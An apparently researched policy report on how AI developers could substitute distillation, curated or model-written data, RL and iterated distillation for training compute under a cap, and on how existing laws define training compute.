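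It is harder to say how much of the teacher's advantage the student keeps when it answers at normal length. The gains from longer reasoning level off on many tasks, and without a reliable way to check answers, the developer may train the student on the teacher's mistakes. *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), from the open-source research group LMSYS, reports a small test in which on-policy distillation taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly without losing performance. This supports the idea that a student can learn to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. The test showed no gain in capability, though, and it used one model on a single machine with eight GPUs.

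## Better training data, including data written by models

Distillation uses a strong model's answers as training data. A developer can also choose, rewrite or create the rest of the data more carefully, which can improve a model without more training FLOP.

### Choosing the text

Web crawls are full of spam, boilerplate and copies. Deduplication removes the copies, so the model doesn't use compute on the same passage repeatedly. Filtering removes the text that looks least useful, usually by scoring every document with a small classifier. Researchers express the benefit as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same performance with half the training compute.

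Researchers at Apple ran one of the larger comparisons of data filters in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They scored 10 million web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained a classifier on the scores to rank a pool of trillions of tokens. They trained more than 500 models, using up to about 1e22 FLOP each, on the top tenth of this ranking or on alternative data. Matching the performance of models trained with their filter took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute with the best existing filters and 4.7 times as much with the unfiltered pool.

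The gain depended heavily on the test. Compared with unfiltered text, the multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 5.2 on MMLU and 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The facts for a science test are concentrated in particular documents, while language skills can be learned from text of all kinds. The specialised models did worse on 39 other benchmarks, averaging 44.2, compared with 46.3 for models trained on text chosen by an existing filter. When the researchers instead matched the text to those 39 benchmarks, the lead over the existing filter on the original ten fell from about 1.7 points to between 0.2 and 0.7. Much of the headline multiplier is therefore specific to the skills that the filter targets.

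Filtering probably doesn't help the largest runs this much. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 1e20 FLOP and the top 30% at 1e23. The Apple researchers fitted a curve in which the best share to keep grows with the fourth root of training compute. If the curve continued, the best filter would keep everything at about 4e25 FLOP, well below the example's starting allowance. Nobody has tested it there, and the researchers note that a different curve might fit better at extreme scales. Supply is also a problem, because the top tenth of one of their pools was 630 billion tokens, and leading models train on more than 15 trillion.

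Choosing the mix of sources has similar limits. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish curation that raises a model's final performance from curation that only gets it there sooner. They trained small models on seven kinds of text, either in equal parts or in proportions picked by five optimisation methods. On a test that weighted the same seven kinds equally, one method was well ahead partway through training, but by the end all five matched the equal mix. On a kind of text missing from the training data, all five clearly beat the equal mix, and the lead lasted.

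They found the same with maths text. From one pool of 5 billion tokens, they selected text to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. When the selection target was more text like the pool, the best method raised average accuracy from 17.2% to 17.5%. When the target was worked maths problems, accuracy rose to 31.3%.

Better training data can make a model learn faster, which helps a developer with limited compute, but this gain may fade over a training run as long as a frontier model's. Lasting gains come when the developer knows which skill it wants and ordinary text contains too few examples of it.

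### Rewriting text with a model

A developer can have a model turn web pages into clearer explanations, or into questions and answers. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports that conversation makes up only 2.7% of web text, although people mostly use these models by chatting with them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of the company's rewritten data matched the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection, so it needed 7.7 times fewer tokens. Compared with the strongest rival set of rewritten text, it needed 2.7 times fewer.

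The rewriting model can be small. DatologyAI found little benefit from rewriters above 3 billion parameters, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found little above 1 billion for most prompts. The rewriter's instructions mattered more than its size, and the models being trained still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

Rewriting therefore takes little compute even at a very large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the developer Arcee's models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. Reading and rewriting 8 trillion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 1e23 FLOP, or 0.02% of the example's starting allowance.

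Writing text from scratch with a strong model takes far more compute. By the earlier rule of thumb, a generator three times the student's size uses as much compute to write a token as the student uses to learn from it. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 partly on text written by the much larger GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. A frontier developer whose generator is no larger than its student would need at most a third as much compute to write a token as to train on it, unless it discarded most of the drafts.

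Better data can also reduce inference compute. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares pairs of models for images and text that differ only in whether DatologyAI curated their pre-training data. At equal answer length, the models pre-trained on curated data were about 17.6 percentage points more accurate, and they tended to write shorter answers.

### What the multipliers are worth under a cap

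The table converts the reported multipliers into years of growth under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year. It includes one more selection method, from *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which picks documents that activate the same parts of a model as the target task does.

| Method | Compared with | Compute multiplier | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
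| Filtering matched to benchmarks (July 2025) | Best existing filters | 1.8–2.8 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Filtering matched to benchmarks (July 2025) | Unfiltered web text | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Selection by neuron activation (April 2026) | Other selection methods | 1.27–2.42 | 0.5–1.9 |
| Rewritten web text (August 2025) | Rival rewritten text | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Rewritten web text (August 2025) | Lightly cleaned web text | 7.7 | 4.4 |

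The rows that compare against raw or lightly cleaned text overstate what a leading developer could still gain. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers already report using rewritten text or gaining from it. The multipliers also can't be multiplied together, because filtering and rewriting partly fix the same bad documents. All of them come from models trained with thousands of times fewer FLOP than a frontier run.

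### Tasks as training data

For RL, the data consists of tasks. An RL environment combines a task, a place to work on it (such as a folder of code with tools for running it) and an automatic way to score the result. A model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves, so a developer needs a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, and people are slow to write them.

Models can write reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K2's developer had models generate whole environments, including tool descriptions, tasks and grading rubrics. This takes little compute. A model with 913 billion parameters could write a million environments of 10,000 tokens each with about 1.8e22 FLOP, and the attempts at solving them would take many times more. It is unclear how much the environments added to Kimi K2's abilities. Rubrics written by models can also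 be wrong, and RL then trains the model towards the mistake.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

The previous section described a developer that trains a model on the best of its own long answers and then uses the improved model as the next teacher. Researchers call this loop iterated distillation and amplification. The long thinking is the amplification step, because it makes the model temporarily stronger, and the training is the distillation step.

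DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. It began with a neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. At first these outputs were useless. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, choosing each move with a tree search that ran the network more than a thousand times. The search chose better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games, and used the improved network to guide the search in the next batch of games.

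After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. At that 2,130-point gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The loop greatly improved the network, but even at the end the network hadn't absorbed most of what search could add.

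Anthony and colleagues published the same idea independently in 2017, as did Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety. Ord's essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), applies it to language models, with long reasoning replacing the tree search. If this kept working, developers could use inference compute to make a model permanently better without a larger pre-training run, and each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. Ord thinks a model trained this way could "credibly learn to improve its own general intelligence", but says it is not at all clear whether the method would work.

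The argument holds only if the developer can tell good answers from bad ones, long thinking produces better answers than the model normally gives, and the gains don't shrink with each round.

### Checking the answers

The rules of Go determine who won a game, and software can similarly check proofs and programs. For essays, Ord suggests that a developer could generate many drafts, edit them over several rounds and keep the ones a model rates highest.

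Without such selection, the model has little to learn. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that when a model trains on its own unselected answers, the updates average out to zero. In practice, the standard procedure still changes the model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of its uncertainty about each token, fell by 60% over four rounds. Two common shortcuts made the model more confident without giving it new information: leaving out unlikely tokens when generating the answers, and training on each answer twice. Without these shortcuts, the entropy stayed flat.

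Some methods check model-written training data without an outside answer key. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a small model from Google's Gemma family only the names of topics. The model wrote questions with worked answers, then had to reach the same answer from the question alone and from a paraphrase of it. The researchers discarded questions that failed this check and those the model already answered correctly every time. They then trained a student copy of the model, which didn't see the worked answers, to match the probabilities of a teacher copy that did. The model's MMLU score rose by 10.2 points.

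This suggests that the loop could extend beyond maths and code, but consistency is a weaker test than correctness, since a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer would pass. Because all the questions came from what the model had already learned, the gain is also more likely to reflect better use of existing knowledge than new knowledge, and Sick and colleagues describe the abilities as latent.

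### Whether longer thinking gives better answers

Reasoning models usually do better with more tokens, up to a plateau. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses mathematically when this should happen. If a model that reviews its attempts can reliably find where they first went wrong, a modest number of sequential attempts can solve problems it would almost never solve in one try. Otherwise, learning from earlier attempts is asymptotically no better than making the same number of separate attempts. The paper also shows that a model can learn the more effective kind of search from ordinary training on records of successful search, which is the distillation half of the loop.

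*LoOPSD* (2026) tested this directly on a small scale. It amplified a 4-billion-parameter model by running part of its computation in a loop, trained the normal model to imitate the looped one, and repeated this for six rounds. With only 128 tokens for reasoning, the model ended at 50.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model taught by an ordinary copy of itself ended at 26.4%, so amplification clearly mattered here. But with so few tokens and such easy problems, the test mostly measures whether a model can learn to solve familiar problems faster, and the loop would have to do more than that to improve the most capable models.

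### Whether the gains last

Models trained on their own output produce less varied output, which is the evidence against a long-running loop. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on all its own programs, right or wrong, for five rounds. The share of tasks it solved on the first try rose from 37.9% to 41.5%. But the number of structurally different correct programs it found in 64 tries fell by a third, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 72.0% to 70.4%.

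That trade is bad for a loop because repeated sampling, one of the main ways to amplify a model, depends on variety. Each round would leave the next with less varied samples to select from. Oh and colleagues found a similar effect after ordinary post-training.

In *Break Step* (2026), models with 1 to 4 billion parameters all lost variety of vocabulary in similar loops, though some much faster than others. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model generally gave less varied answers after distillation from its own full responses than after RL. In the worst case, which researchers call model collapse, performance gets steadily worse and the model forgets its original data. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) names mixing real data into every round as one remedy.

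Long and colleagues found another way to preserve a model's variety. Their method adjusts the model's internal signals while it writes the training data, then restores them before training. After five rounds, the model kept 90% of its original variety and solved 72.6% of tasks within 64 tries, while its first-try success still rose to 40.3%. They didn't select the data for correctness, so the result doesn't show how a loop with reliable checking would behave. *Search-E1* (2026) is closer to such a loop. Its method alternates RL, which rewards correct results, with self-distillation, and can repeat the cycle for several rounds.

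Even a loop that avoids collapse can run out of gains, as AlphaGo Zero did. Ord notes that the loop could also fail with language models if each new model needs many more parameters to absorb the last one's reasoning, or if the engineering takes years. Needing more parameters would bring the developer back to the compute cap, since a larger model takes more FLOP to pre-train.

### The falling cost of generating data

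A loop needs huge numbers of long answers, so it becomes more practical as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla sees evidence that the preconditions for the loop are in place in the trend towards smaller, overtrained models and in the falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which drops by a median of 73-fold a year. He also cites Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the price per token falls at a fixed level of performance, which range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

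The 73-fold yearly fall in price applies to results that some model could already achieve, but the loop needs answers better than the newest model normally gives. At that rate, a developer can soon produce last year's best reasoning very cheaply, which is useful for training small models. The fall in price doesn't mean that today's best answers are cheap, or that training on them will make the next model's best answers better. Ruiloba Portilla accepts that his data can't show whether any company is running the loop.

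## What happened when developers slowed pre-training or lacked chips

No government has capped growth in training compute, so nobody has seen how developers substitute for compute under a cap. But some companies have built better models without larger training runs, either by choice or because they couldn't get enough chips. Their results give a rough idea of what the substitutes achieve together.

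The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows index scores as Epoch AI listed them in September 2026, next to training compute from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. For GPT-4.5, the table uses ten times GPT-4's compute, a figure from the blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

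| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0e24 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | about 2e26 | 137.6 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | probably under 1e25 | 146.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5e26 | 146.9 |
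| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146.1 |

The figures for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are fairly reliable because both companies published many details. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

### GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model that OpenAI trained with less compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase between generations would have required about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. The actual figure is probably between 2e25 and 2e26. Estimates for GPT-4.5 start at about 2e26, and a comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*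 implies 3e26 to 6e26. GPT-5 still scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 five months later. GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by 11.4 points after almost two years.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to how little compute developers had been using for post-training. Until about September 2024, most used a hundred times as much for pre-training. RL on reasoning then made post-training far more useful. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

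OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time. It was under pressure from competitors, above all in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster".

Pre-training still worked. tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as this relationship would suggest for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen RL because it was the cheaper way to improve its models, whereas a developer under a compute cap would have to use it.

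OpenAI's training compute happened to grow at almost exactly the rate in the example's growth cap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It rose by a factor of about 3.1 in 2.4 years, or 0.21 OOM a year, while the index rose 23.8 points. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's compute and nearly two years of better methods, scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, so the half an order of magnitude added by GPT-5 should explain at most about 6 points. By this estimate, at least three-quarters of the rise came from substitutes for compute, including better algorithms and data. If GPT-5 took 2e26 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, the substitutes' share would be only about half.

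OpenAI did not train under such a cap, though. A cap that started from GPT-4's compute would have allowed about 5e25 FLOP by February 2025 and prohibited GPT-4.5. OpenAI could learn from training GPT-4.5 before it trained GPT-5, and it may have used GPT-4.5 to write training data for smaller models.

OpenAI's compute outside the final training run also kept growing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on research compute, which includes final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A growth cap would not limit experiments, so OpenAI's situation resembled a cap in this respect. But GPT-5 is only evidence that a developer can progress with a smaller final run, not that it can progress with fewer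 chips.

### The index rose faster while the best models grew slowly

The same pattern appears across the industry. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. The largest training runs still grew about 5x a year, but they didn't produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Grok 4 used about eight times GPT-5's training compute but scored 3 points lower.

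Reasoning models could still explain the break in April 2024, even though the first one, o1-preview, came out five months later. Epoch AI's method forces the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would appear as an earlier bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models.

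The three measures that sped up consist largely of maths and programming, where software can check answers and RL works best. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts, without tools, to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI could have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, or the substitutes may have helped much less on tasks that developers did not train for. The index also doesn't adjust for the extra inference compute that reasoning models use per question.

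It is unclear whether training compute for the best models still grew slowly in 2026. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that post-training could keep growing rapidly for little more than another year, after which developers would have to return to larger training runs. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because there seems to be no public FLOP estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Epoch AI says only that training very likely took more than 1e25 FLOP.

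Indirect evidence suggests that larger runs have at least become possible. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall faster in February 2026, though better methods can cause this without more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that one striking result on agentic tasks may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

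The index rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the early growth of RL had caused all of the acceleration, the rate should have dropped in the later period. Either the substitutes kept working or developers returned to larger runs, and we can't tell which without FLOP figures. So only the acceleration up to late 2025 is good evidence for substitution.

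### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Chinese companies have less compute than American ones mainly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by the law and policy site Just Security. The gap between individual companies is often wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China makes its own AI chips, but developers prefer Western chips when they can get them because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

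Despite this, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag may have shrunk since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first American model to pass that level. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

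These lag estimates rely on public release dates and benchmarks. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

Chinese companies have also had someone to follow. Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with a tenth of the compute to keep up, and doubts that any of them closes a tenfold gap:

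- **Finding better methods.** Companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay more for researchers, so they probably find more improvements themselves.
- **Copying known methods.** DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But a follower still needs months for its own training run, and leaders can copy from followers too.
- **Training on a leader's outputs.** Epoch AI weakly concludes that this saves several-fold compute across a broad range of abilities. On a single benchmark such as MATH, the saving can be a factor of a hundred or more.

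There is good evidence that Chinese companies have used the outputs of American models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on agentic coding, where Chinese models now come closest to American ones. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

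It is harder to say how much all this helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic described "very mixed" and points out that nobody knows how much other use of the models went undetected.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. IFP calculated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

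The figures are consistent, but the evidence on distillation is thin and comes largely from DeepSeek's experiments with R1. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, 6.5 months corresponds to about four times the compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold". ChinaTalk suspects the full benefit of following is larger. Followers can also buy training data and RL environments months later at a much lower price, hear about methods that already work, or steal secrets.

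Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If these measures hold and the lag then widens, that would support ChinaTalk's estimate. But a coding agent's actions stay visible to its users, so Chinese developers can still train on those.

A developer under a growth cap would keep its chips for experiments, RL and inference, whereas Chinese companies are short of compute for all of these. However, their compute has been growing, and Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap between China and the United States hasn't changed much over time. That would explain why the lag has stayed fairly constant. Under a growth cap, the largest run would fall further below trend every year, so the lag should keep growing.

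### How much of the gain was one-time

DeepSeek's models isolate the one-time gain from switching to reasoning better than most. R1 used the same pre-trained base as DeepSeek-V3 and took about 18% more compute in total. It came out less than a month later and scored 6.6 points higher. At the frontier, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models started about 5 points above the line for ordinary models in September 2024. The switch therefore brought roughly 5 to 7 points at once, or four to six months of progress at the current rate.

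That jump explains about a quarter of the gap between the frontier trend and the older trend, which had reached about 18 points by June 2026. The rest came from faster progress afterwards, including the rapid growth of RL from a very small base and possibly the return of larger runs.

Chinese models give a rough idea of how fast progress can continue after the jump if training compute stays flat. Kimi K2 Thinking used about as much training compute as R1 and scored 6.4 points higher nine and a half months later. That is about 8 points a year, though the error ranges of the two scores allow anything from 4 to 13. Over the same months, the frontier trend line rose about 11 points, and the record, which moves in steps, rose 7.6. On these figures, models with flat training compute improved about 60% to 85% as fast as the frontier.

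IFP's conversion between compute and time gives another estimate of the delay. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, ten times is worth about 11. After three years, the example's cap leaves the largest run about 7 to 30 times smaller than it would otherwise be. The developer would then be about 9 to 16 months behind, having made 55% to 75% of its normal progress. This probably overstates the delay, because IFP's ratio covers all of a company's compute and a cap would restrict only one run.

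Both estimates could be too optimistic for the leading developer. Moonshot could learn from stronger models, but if every country enforced the cap, the leader would have none to learn from. A developer capped now would also have already made the switch to reasoning, and many developers have increased RL far beyond its original tiny share of training compute. To repeat gains of that size, a developer would need to find another method that takes as little compute to scale up as RL did in 2024.

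## Which substitutes each definition of training compute counts

How much a growth cap slows a developer depends on how the regulator defines training compute. A narrow definition leaves most substitutes uncapped, while a wider one covers more of them but is harder to verify. Existing laws and proposals use quite different definitions. Most set a threshold that triggers duties such as testing and reporting, and one proposed agreement would ban runs above a ceiling. None of them is a growth cap, but anyone drafting one would probably borrow a definition from them.

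### Five definitions

From narrow to wide, a regulator could count:

- Pre-training only: the FLOP of the first large run on text.
- The final run: the run that produces the finished model, including its post-training.
- Weight ancestry: the final run plus every earlier run whose weights the developer reused.
- Full ancestry: all of that, plus the compute for training teachers and reward models and for running them to write or grade training data.
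- The company total: everything the developer computes in a year, for any purpose.

The table shows whether each definition includes the compute a substitute needs beyond an ordinary training run. Scaffolding means the software around a model, such as a coding environment or a web browser.

| Substitute | Pre-training only | Final run | Weight ancestry | Full ancestry | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
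| Deployed inference | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Missed | Partly | Partly | Counted | Counted |
| Overtraining | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted | Partly |
| Generated data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted | Partly |
| Curated data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Counted |
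| Reuse of old weights | Missed | Missed | Counted | Counted | Partly |
| Tools and scaffolding | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Research experiments | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Closest rule | Executive Order 14110, on one reading | Executive Order 14110, on another; MIRI's proposal | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, without the training of teachers | None |

A definition that covers only the final run counts only part of the compute used for RL. The developer trains its reward models in separate runs, and a rule might include only the compute that updates the parameters. That would leave out the compute used to generate the attempts, which is at least a quarter of the FLOP.

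Every definition counts the compute used in overtraining, but this does little to restrain it, because a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same number of FLOP.

Counting a substitute's compute also does little when the substitute needs hardly any. Filtering a web crawl takes few FLOP, and the gain comes from knowing which text to keep. Tools are similar. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, points out that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, on the same training compute.

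The company total leaves out other companies' compute, which a developer can benefit from by buying generated data, learning from a competitor's model or starting from weights that someone else released. An annual count also leaves out the compute used to train the developer's own weights in earlier years, which it can reuse. The table assumes that the developer keeps its weights private. If it publishes them, the total also leaves out its customers' inference.

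A regulator that chooses a wide definition also has to recalculate the starting allowance. The 5e26 FLOP in the running example comes from an Epoch AI estimate that excludes generated data. If the regulator kept that number but began counting ancestry, the cap would immediately become tighter.

### Counting a model's ancestry

To count ancestry, a regulator can draw a causal graph. Each training run is a point, and an arrow leads from run A to run B if B started from A's weights or learned from A's outputs. The compute of a model M is then

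C(M) = F(M) + Σ F(R),

where F is the FLOP of one run, including the writing of its data, and the sum covers every run R from which a path of arrows leads to M. Each run counts once, even if several paths lead from it to M. A base model that both the teacher and the student started from therefore enters the sum only once.

Counting ancestry closes the loophole of continuing to train a model each year. In the earlier example, the ancestry count is 4.5e27 FLOP, which exceeds the allowance of 2.0e27.

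The graph is hard to draw, however, because it has no natural boundary. The public web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model trained on a recent crawl descends from most of the chatbots that people use. A failed run is also one of the causes of the next model if engineers learned from it what to avoid. If the regulator included such runs, each new model would inherit almost all the compute the company had ever used.

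The sum also counts all of a teacher's compute toward its student, even if the teacher's influence was slight, as when the student trains on only ten of its answers. If the teacher used the whole allowance, any student exceeds it, including a small, weak one that the developer only wants for serving customers cheaply. Strictly applied, a cap on full ancestry would ban distillation from the best lawful model.

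One compromise would be to count either the total compute of all runs along the line of weights or the largest teacher's total, whichever is higher. This would catch developers who continue training the same weights each year, as well as any student of a giant model from before the cap, while allowing students of lawful teachers. But it would miss iterated distillation and amplification, where every teacher can be lawful.

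### What existing rules count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 1e26 operations, but it did not define training precisely. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, while Epoch AI describes the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute together. The order is no longer in force, so the question will remain unresolved.

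California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same 1e26 figure with a clearer definition. It counts the compute of the original run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. It doesn't count compute used for teacher models or data generation. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a larger gap. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 1e26.

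New York's RAISE Act treated distillation differently. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the Act covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by distilling one of these, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations the distillation used. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and may have removed the distillation clause.

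Ruiloba Portilla describes three limits in MIRI's proposed agreement. Training runs above 1e22 FLOP would need a declaration, approval and oversight. Training runs above 1e24 FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP. The post-training limit would apply even to a model that already exists. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 6e23 FLOP more than training its base model, six times that limit. The limits would not cover longer reasoning when a model is used, but Ruiloba Portilla suggests adjusting the thresholds for the gains it can bring.

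The European Union has the widest definition in force. The AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this generally includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it starts from existing weights or merges several sets of them, it must also count the compute that trained them.

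The Commission lets developers exclude the compute used to train teachers and reward models, to test the model, and to run experiments that help only through what people learn from them. They can also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This is practical, but it creates a loophole, since a developer could publish its model's answers and then train on them.

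The rules are less clear about distilled models. In its guidelines, the European Commission regards everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundaries. A legal commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), concludes that smaller versions inherit the larger model's status as a general-purpose model. Yet the guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's total. Both can hold if a company's own distilled model shares its parent's duties, while a student of another company's model has to pass 1e25 FLOP by itself.

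A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5e26 FLOP, that limit is about 1.7e26, or 17 times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 1e25 FLOP, which is 50 times lower than in this example.

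These rules are loose because they only determine which companies have duties. Under a growth cap, the one-third rule would let a second company take a model that had already used its whole compute allowance and train it with nearly a third more. That extra compute equals about seven months of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, which equals about another seven months of growth.

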